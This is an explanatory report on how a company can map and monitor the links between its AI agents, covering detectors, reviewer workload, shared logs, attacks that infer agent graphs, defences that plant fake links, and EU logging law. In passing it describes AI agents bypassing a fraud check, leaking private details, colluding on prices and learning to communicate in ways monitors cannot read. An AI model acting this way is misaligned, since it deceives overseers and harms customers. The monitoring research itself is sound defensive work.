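Comparing two incomplete records can also give a rough idea of how many links are missing from both. Suppose the traces contain 40 links, the gateway's log contains 30, and 24 appear in both. Together they contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different links.

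The gateway caught 24 of the 40 links in the traces, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all links, then its 30 links are 60 per cent of the total:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50 links.

Four would therefore be missing from both records. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate leaves out any link that could not have appeared in either record. If ten more links run through shared folders, the counts of 40, 30 and 24 don't change, so the estimate stays at 50 although the true total is 60.

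The estimate is also too low when the same links tend to appear in both records. Suppose there are really 70 links, and 20 are so busy that they always appear in both. Of the 50 quiet ones, 40 per cent appear in the traces and 20 per cent in the gateway record, independently of each other. The traces then contain 20 + 20 = 40 links, the gateway record 20 + 10 = 30, and both contain 20 + 4 = 24. These are the same three counts as before, so the estimate is still 50, which is 20 too low.

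The estimate can also be too high if the traces mostly cover calls inside programs and the gateway mostly covers calls between machines, because few calls will then appear in both. The insurer would learn more by sending harmless test messages through every channel it knows about, including the claims folder, and counting how many appear in the graph.

### Five simple tests

Once the graph exists, a program can check it every few minutes without machine learning. The limits below are examples that would suit the insurer.

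| Test | Alert when | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the design | A link is not among the four planned ones | Someone changed the workflow and not the list |
| New pair | Two agents communicate for the first time in 90 days | A yearly job |
| Loop | One agent calls another more than five times on one claim | Retries after a timeout |
| Chain length | A task passes through more than three links | An extra copy started for a large batch |
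| Fan-out | An agent contacts more receivers in an hour than in any hour last month | A new product line |

Policy Lookup's request to Payment would trigger the tests for design, new pairs and fan-out, since Policy Lookup normally contacts no other agents. It would not trigger the test for chain length, because the route from Intake through Policy Lookup and Payment to Reporting has three links, the same as the longest planned route.

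The design test should use the planned links rather than the permitted graph, because the permitted graph may include Policy Lookup's request. The new-pair test should use the agents' permanent names, because otherwise every new copy of Payment would raise an alert.

The number of runs flagged as loops depends on how a loop is defined. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) counts a run as a loop if it invokes any agent or tool more than once. By this rule, 1,484 of 4,725 runs (31 per cent) in one collection were loops, as were 320 of 894 (36 per cent) in another. The smaller collection used both good and deliberately poor instructions, so half of its set-ups may have made problems more likely. But the rule would also flag an agent that looks up two policies for one customer, so the insurer is better off setting a limit on repetitions.

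Limiting the length of delegation chains in software may work better than sending an alert. Kovrr recommends setting this limit in the configuration because monitors can miss short-lived sub-agents. The insurer could refuse any task that has already passed through three links.

### Detectors that learn from the graph

Researchers have also built detectors that learn what normal or malicious communication looks like. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the text that agents produce and exchange into lists of numbers, one for each agent and one for each link. A *graph neural network* updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that send it messages. After several updates, each agent's list also reflects agents a few links away. A classifier then uses the list to estimate the probability that someone has attacked the agent, and G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links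 of the agents it flags.

The researchers trained G-Safeguard on simulated discussions, many about exam-style questions, in which they told some agents to spread false answers. In tests with planted memories, its recognition accuracy was mostly above 75 per cent. The main results don't separate missed attackers from false alarms. The training groups had eight agents, but the detector also helped larger groups. With 65 agents, it cut the share that behaved maliciously or wrongly after three rounds from 51 to 12 per cent.

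G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, which few companies have. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, trained their detector, XG-Guard, on normal conversations only. It averages what all the agents say to find the theme of a discussion, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. Its AUC, the chance that a random attacker gets a higher score than a random normal agent, ranged from 87 to 99.6 per cent. (The text claims over 90 per cent in every setting, but the results table contains an 87.1 and an 89.8.)

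These scores don't show how many false alarms a company would get. XG-Guard labelled the three highest-scoring agents as attackers every time, so on a day without an attack at the insurer, it would flag three of the five agents. Comparing agents against a common theme also suits a debate better than a workflow, where agents may write about different subjects because they have different jobs. Payment writes about bank accounts, for example, and Intake about car accidents.

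Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check a message before the receiving agent gets it. SAIGuard uses a graph neural network to estimate how the message would affect every agent, then tries to reconstruct the result with a model trained on normal traffic. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual message. The threshold is

m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where m is the median error on normal traffic and MAD is the median distance from m. A multiplier well below 3 produced too many false alarms, and one well above it missed attacks.

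In a test with planted memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0 per cent of the attacks, and 98.4 per cent of its alerts were correct. The usual set-up has eight agents and three attacks. If three in eight of the tested messages were malicious, the false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent. At that rate, if only one message in 1,000 were malicious, about one alert in eleven would be real.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, score whole workflows instead of agents or messages. Each step is a point in the graph, and the links record delegation, data flow and order. Skynet learns from normal workflows and from copies altered to break normal patterns, for example by giving an agent the wrong role. It groups the normal workflows into several types with centres c₁, c₂ and so on, and scores a new workflow z by its squared distance from the nearest one:

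S = min ‖z − cₖ‖².

Zhang and colleagues report that Skynet caught most of the bad workflows in three public benchmarks, with false alarms below 1 per cent. They set the threshold from normal training data, so the false-alarm rate may rise when a company's normal work changes. They also assume that nobody can forge agents' identities or tamper with the records.

The closest match to the insurer's problem is an older paper, *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It describes a method that builds a permitted graph from a system's configuration and an observed graph from its traces, then uses rules and language models to examine the agents, links and paths. The researchers, from Visa and George Mason University, warn that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false alarms, so they have security experts refine the list of suspicious paths.

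One of SentinelAgent's two case studies is an email assistant in which a Classifier passes messages to a Summarizer or a Responder. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into sending a false reply. SentinelAgent found the attack, but the path from Classifier to Responder is also the normal path for an automatic reply. The detector therefore couldn't distinguish the two by the links alone and also had to examine the email's text and the reply's recipient.

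| Detector | Learns from | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | Simulated conversations | Mostly above 75% accuracy | Not given separately |
| XG-Guard | Normal conversations | Simulated conversations | AUC of 87–99.6% | Always flags three agents |
| SAIGuard | Normal conversations | Simulated conversations | 99.0% of attacks in one test | About 1%, if 3 in 8 messages were attacks |
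| Skynet | Normal workflows | Three public benchmarks | High recall | Below 1% |
| SentinelAgent | Configuration and expert review | Two staged case studies | Found the staged attacks | Not measured |

None of these tests used real company traffic. Most of the simulated conversations relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a detector's performance can depend on the model behind the agents. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on agents solving puzzles in simulated escape rooms, and released 5,200 traces from five models with every step labelled. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples and missed subtle errors, and their performance varied from one model to another. Between 8 and 30 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so a monitor that checked only final results would have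 missed them.

Errors like these can happen without an attacker. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the graph detectors it reviews, including G-Safeguard and SentinelAgent, target attacks such as prompt injection and collusion, and that their evaluations don't centre on harmless-looking faults such as out-of-date information. Policy Lookup may have called Payment because of a badly worded instruction, and these evaluations provide the least evidence about that kind of case.

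Timing is another obstacle. G-Safeguard examines agents at the end of each round of discussion, but the insurer's agents start whenever work arrives. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which detects attacks from the numbers inside a model as it runs, notes that agents working independently can't be lined up in rounds. Its method also requires access to those numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway can log.

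Any detector that learns from a company's own traffic can also learn to treat an unplanned link as normal. This would happen to the link from Policy Lookup to Payment if Policy Lookup had called Payment every day during the training period. A comparison with the four planned links would still find it.

### What reviewers can handle

The person reviewing an alert has to work out what happened. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers a graph of how information flows between agents. They also suggest attaching a readable summary to every handoff, with its objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context, so that reviewers don't have to open the full message.

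*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such graph, AgentSeer, built from traces recorded with MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning work. One part of the display shows each model call as an action, with arrows for the information passed between actions. The other shows the agents, tools and memories involved. A reviewer can select an action and see which components it used, including a memory that carried information to a later step.

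The researchers tried AgentSeer on six agents that analysed sales for an online shop. Four questions from a user produced 29 actions. The researchers used AgentSeer's graph to choose where to insert attacks, though the tool doesn't detect attacks itself. Between 13 and 87 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the action, so knowing where a message enters the system can matter a great deal.

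At the same rate of about seven actions per question, the insurer's 400 claims would produce 2,900 actions a day, more than anyone can study. Reid and colleagues call this problem *oversight saturation*. Agents work faster than people can check them, and reviewers facing constant requests begin to trust the system too readily or approve things by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

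Even a good detector creates extra work. If a company handles 10,000 tasks a day and its detector raises false alarms on 1 per cent of them, there would be 100 false alerts a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and tracking how long alerts wait and how often reviewers overrule the agents. When the workload exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. It can let software handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse and have people handle large or irreversible ones. At the insurer, a wrong entry in Reporting could wait until morning, but a transfer from Payment probably couldn't. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent.

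To test whether any of this works, Reid and colleagues suggest that a company pick completed workflows and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have intervened. The company would measure the reviewers' accuracy, the time they took, the handoffs they missed and their confidence. It could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. These proposals have no results yet. The insurer could start with ten old claims.

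If developers train agents to score well with a monitor, the agents may learn to communicate in ways the monitor can't read. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the monitor's scores and the content of agents' messages out of any training signal.

Even a skilled reviewer with a complete graph will be unable to trace some harms to a single step. Suppose Intake rounds up a repair estimate, Policy Lookup shortens a clause about exclusions, Fraud Check gives the claim a borderline pass and Payment sends the money. The insurer overpays, even though each step was reasonable given what the agent had received. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*, in which the harm comes from the interaction between agents and no step is decisive.

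Better records help when an entry is missing or the decisive step is hard to find. They don't help when no single agent is at fault, and a reviewer under pressure to name one may choose Payment because it acted last. Reid and colleagues would attribute such a harm to the whole set of agents and assign responsibility in advance to a role, such as the owner of the system. For the insurer, that means naming someone who answers for the claims process from Intake to Reporting, including the links between departments.

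## Who may see the records: partners, employees, attackers and regulators

The person who is responsible for the claims process can read the insurer's own records, but some claims will also involve other companies' agents. Suppose Intake uses A2A to ask a repair garage's agent for a quote, and the garage's agent asks a parts supplier's agent for prices before replying. The insurer's graph will include the link from Intake to the garage, but not the link from the garage to the parts supplier.

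This is deliberate, because A2A hides a remote agent's inner workings from its caller. Intake can request a task's recent messages, but the garage's server may return fewer than requested. Intake can also request a list of tasks, but the list includes only those Intake has permission to see. The garage's exchange with the supplier is a separate task between two other companies, so the insurer can add it to the record only if one of them agrees to share it.

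### What a company can monitor beyond its own agents

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets the rules for every agent and can require identifiers, traces and access logs from all of them. Even so, it may be unable to see what an agent does. For example, an agent that the insurer rents from a supplier belongs in this tier even if the only log is on the supplier's platform.

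A company can leave this tier without noticing. If a customer uses a personal AI agent to fill in the insurer's online claim form, the system now includes an agent that the insurer doesn't govern, and the log will probably record the agent as "customer".

Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow shared rules, which they write themselves or accept from a platform such as a marketplace. An organisation here can be a department, so the insurer's claims and finance teams might qualify if each runs its own agents. Each participant can monitor its own agents and the messages that cross its boundary. To trace a task beyond that boundary, Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents and a joint log in which each participant signs its own agents' entries.

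The garage might sign log entries recording that its agent received Intake's request at 10:42 and contacted the supplier at 10:43. The signature shows that the garage committed to these entries and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that they are true or complete. The insurer can check the 10:42 entry against its own log, but it can check the 10:43 entry only if the supplier also shares its records.

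The participants also have to agree on what words mean. The insurer might use "authorised" to mean that the policy covers the repair, while the garage takes it as a promise to pay. Both logs would contain the same word, so neither would show the misunderstanding.

Some patterns are visible only to whoever runs the shared platform. In an example from Reid and colleagues, each seller's agent learns that rivals will match any price cut, so prices settle above the competitive level. The agents never exchange a message, and each seller's log looks normal. The marketplace's operator could notice the prices moving together if it has data from all the sellers.

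Companies may be reluctant to hand over that data, but they don't always have to share customers' records. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead. The trial shows only that banks will sometimes cooperate in this way, because it didn't test the monitoring of agents.

In *open environments*, no central body sets the rules. The insurer can log what its own agents send and receive, along with the names other agents give, but it can't make those agents identify themselves truthfully. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 agents per person. A graph with one node for each name could therefore make one person's agents look like dozens of independent parties.

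Reid and colleagues note that agents in open environments have no widely trusted issuer of credentials and no central platform that could monitor the whole graph. Proposals for combining partial records from volunteers are at an early stage. For now, the insurer can treat every unknown agent as untrusted, log each exchange at its own boundary and limit what its agents may do in response.

### How much of each message to keep

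A joint log could also show the garage customer information it has no reason to see. The insurer has the same problem internally, because anyone who can search a log of full messages can read customers' bank details and descriptions of injuries. OpenTelemetry's conventions avoid this by leaving out the message text by default.

How much this default limits an investigation depends on the question:

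| Question | Sender, receiver and time | Task and authority added | Content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Policy Lookup contact Payment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had it done so before? | Yes, if older logs exist | Yes, if older logs exist | Yes, if older logs exist |
| Which claim was it about? | Only a guess from timing | Yes | Yes |
| Whose order was Payment following? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did Payment receive the handler's condition about the invoice? | No | No | Yes |
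| Which customer details reached the garage? | No | No | Yes |

Adding identifiers for the task and the authority makes it possible to answer two more questions with little loss of customers' privacy. Only the last two questions require reading the text.

The question about customer details can matter because agents leak information while trying to be helpful. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents told to keep something private still disclosed it, for example by passing on when a third person was available. Intake might tell the garage that a customer can't collect the car until they leave hospital. The garage then knows something about the customer's health that nobody meant to share, and the insurer can't take it back. Several messages that are harmless on their own can also reveal something private when combined, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss this.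 The insurer needs a copy of the messages to prove what leaked, but the same information could also leak from that copy.

As a compromise, the agents can work with placeholders for names, birth dates and account numbers. In Reid and colleagues' version, separate software fills in the real values just before a message leaves, and only those the recipient is allowed to have. If the insurer logs each message before this step, an investigator can still see that Payment was told to wait for an invoice, but not the customer's name. This works well for fixed fields but less well for a customer's own account of an accident, which could contain anything.

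Leaving the content out of the log protects customers more than employees. If the authority field names the claims handler, and forty handlers deal with 400 claims a day, the log holds about ten timed orders a day for each handler. A manager could use the log to find out who works slowly or takes long lunches, although the insurer collected the data to trace payments. The insurer could store a code instead of the handler's name, and require a second person's approval to look the name up.

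### Why outsiders might want the graph

The graph can be sensitive even if it contains no personal data. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers could use the graph to target the most important agents, and that competitors could copy a design that took effort to develop.

*Betweenness centrality* is a measure of an agent's importance based on how many of the shortest routes between other agents pass through it. In the insurer's planned graph, Fraud Check and Payment each lie on two such routes and the other three agents lie on none, so an attacker with the graph would know to start with those two. The observed graph would be even more useful to the attacker, because it contains the link from Policy Lookup to Payment that avoids Fraud Check.

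The risk of copying is probably small for the insurer, since four links between five agents are too simple to be a trade secret. The risk matters more to companies that have spent money finding the best arrangement for a large group of agents.

An attacker may be able to work out the graph without stealing it. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well someone who controls a single agent could infer the connections among all the others. Their method recognises agents by how they write, so removing the agents' names from messages doesn't defeat it.

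They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that the method found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a scale where 1 is a perfect result, WebWeaver scored 0.87 to 1.00 when it could get other agents to reveal their conversations, and 0.79 to 0.82 when it couldn't.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew which agents were taking part and had sample conversations to learn from. Xiong and colleagues used groups of 5 to 20 agents, all running on small open models, and didn't test a live system. WebWeaver also ignores the direction of links, so it could show that Fraud Check and Payment are connected but not which one instructs the other. The results show that the graph can leak through ordinary messages, but not how often the attack would work against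 a company.

### Hiding the graph with false links

He and colleagues propose MIRAGE, a defence against an outsider who can only send questions and read the answers. The outsider may trick the system into including its agents' intermediate work in an answer, then look for signs that one agent used another's output. With MIRAGE, the agents still communicate over the real links, but the text that outsiders can obtain suggests different ones.

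*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already has copies of the agents' real messages, perhaps from a leaked memory. Rewriting the answers wouldn't help then, so Illusion makes the agents send one another extra, fake messages, chosen to have little effect on the final result.

| Work | What the attacker has | F1 before the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
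| WebWeaver | Control of one agent | 0.87–1.00 | 0.72–1.00 with a safety filter |
| MIRAGE | Answers to questions | 0.56–0.71 with simpler defences | 0.39–0.52 |
| Illusion | Copies of messages | Over 0.87 | 0.62 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and test systems differ. Neither MIRAGE nor Illusion hides everything. In the MIRAGE tests, the attacker's AUC for telling real links from absent ones was still 64 to 68 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent.

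Illusion adds false links without removing any real ones. If an attacker recovers all four of the insurer's planned links along with three fake ones, precision is 4/7 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.73. That is more than a quarter below a perfect score, yet the attacker's list still contains every real link. A lower F1 score therefore doesn't show that the important agents are safe.

Filtering out messages that looked fake didn't help the attackers much, because it also removed real ones, and the stronger attack's F1 fell to about 0.5.

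The defence used fairly few extra tokens, around 1,000 for three fake links. Cheung and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, arrangement and question set, and in 16 of them they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in accuracy. But the tests used exam questions and programming tasks, so they don't show whether it is safe to send fake messages to an agent that moves money.

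### What the disguise does to monitoring

Both defences could also mislead the people meant to oversee the agents. With MIRAGE, the insurer's own staff can keep a correct record, but a partner or auditor who receives the outsiders' version gets a false one, which would defeat the purpose of a joint log.

Illusion would also interfere with the company's own monitoring, because its fake messages travel between real agents and a gateway would log them like any others. With three fake links, the insurer's traffic matrix would have seven active links instead of the planned four, and the test for departures from the design would raise three false alerts. The insurer could add the fake links to its list of expected ones, but if one of them ran from Policy Lookup to Payment, the test would no longer flag a real request for a transfer.

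To avoid this, the insurer would have to mark each fake message in a record that only its reviewers can read. Anyone who stole that record would have the real graph. The experiments with MIRAGE and Illusion measured how well each fooled attackers and whether the agents still did their jobs, but not whether a company's own monitors could still find an unplanned link.

Ordinary access controls look like the better choice for the insurer. The insurer can limit who may read the full graph, keep agents' intermediate work out of answers to customers, and give the garage only the entries for tasks they share. These controls would not stop an attacker who already controls an agent, but they also don't put false links in the insurer's record.

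### What the EU requires of logs

Regulators may also ask to see the records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Both articles cover only logs the organisation controls, so neither would make the insurer responsible for records at the garage. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Authorities can request the provider's logs under Article 21.

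None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

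The insurer's agents may never fall under these rules, because they handle car claims and Annex III's insurance entry covers only AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies. A health insurer that used similar agents to price its policies would be covered.

Even for high-risk systems, these articles don't explicitly require a record of which agents communicate. Article 12 lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act states the log's purpose and lets the provider choose the fields.

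A provider could still need to record some links to meet that purpose. If one agent in a high-risk system can bypass another agent's safety check, the call that does so seems to be an event that would help identify a risk. A log that omitted the call would be hard to defend, but this is an interpretation of a general duty. Reid and colleagues also leave open how existing law applies to agents' conduct.

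The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and requires it to delete or anonymise the data once that purpose no longer requires it. This favours keeping different fields for different periods. The insurer might keep the sender, receiver, time and task for a year, so that it can recognise an annual job, but delete the text of messages after 30 days unless someone is investigating the claim.
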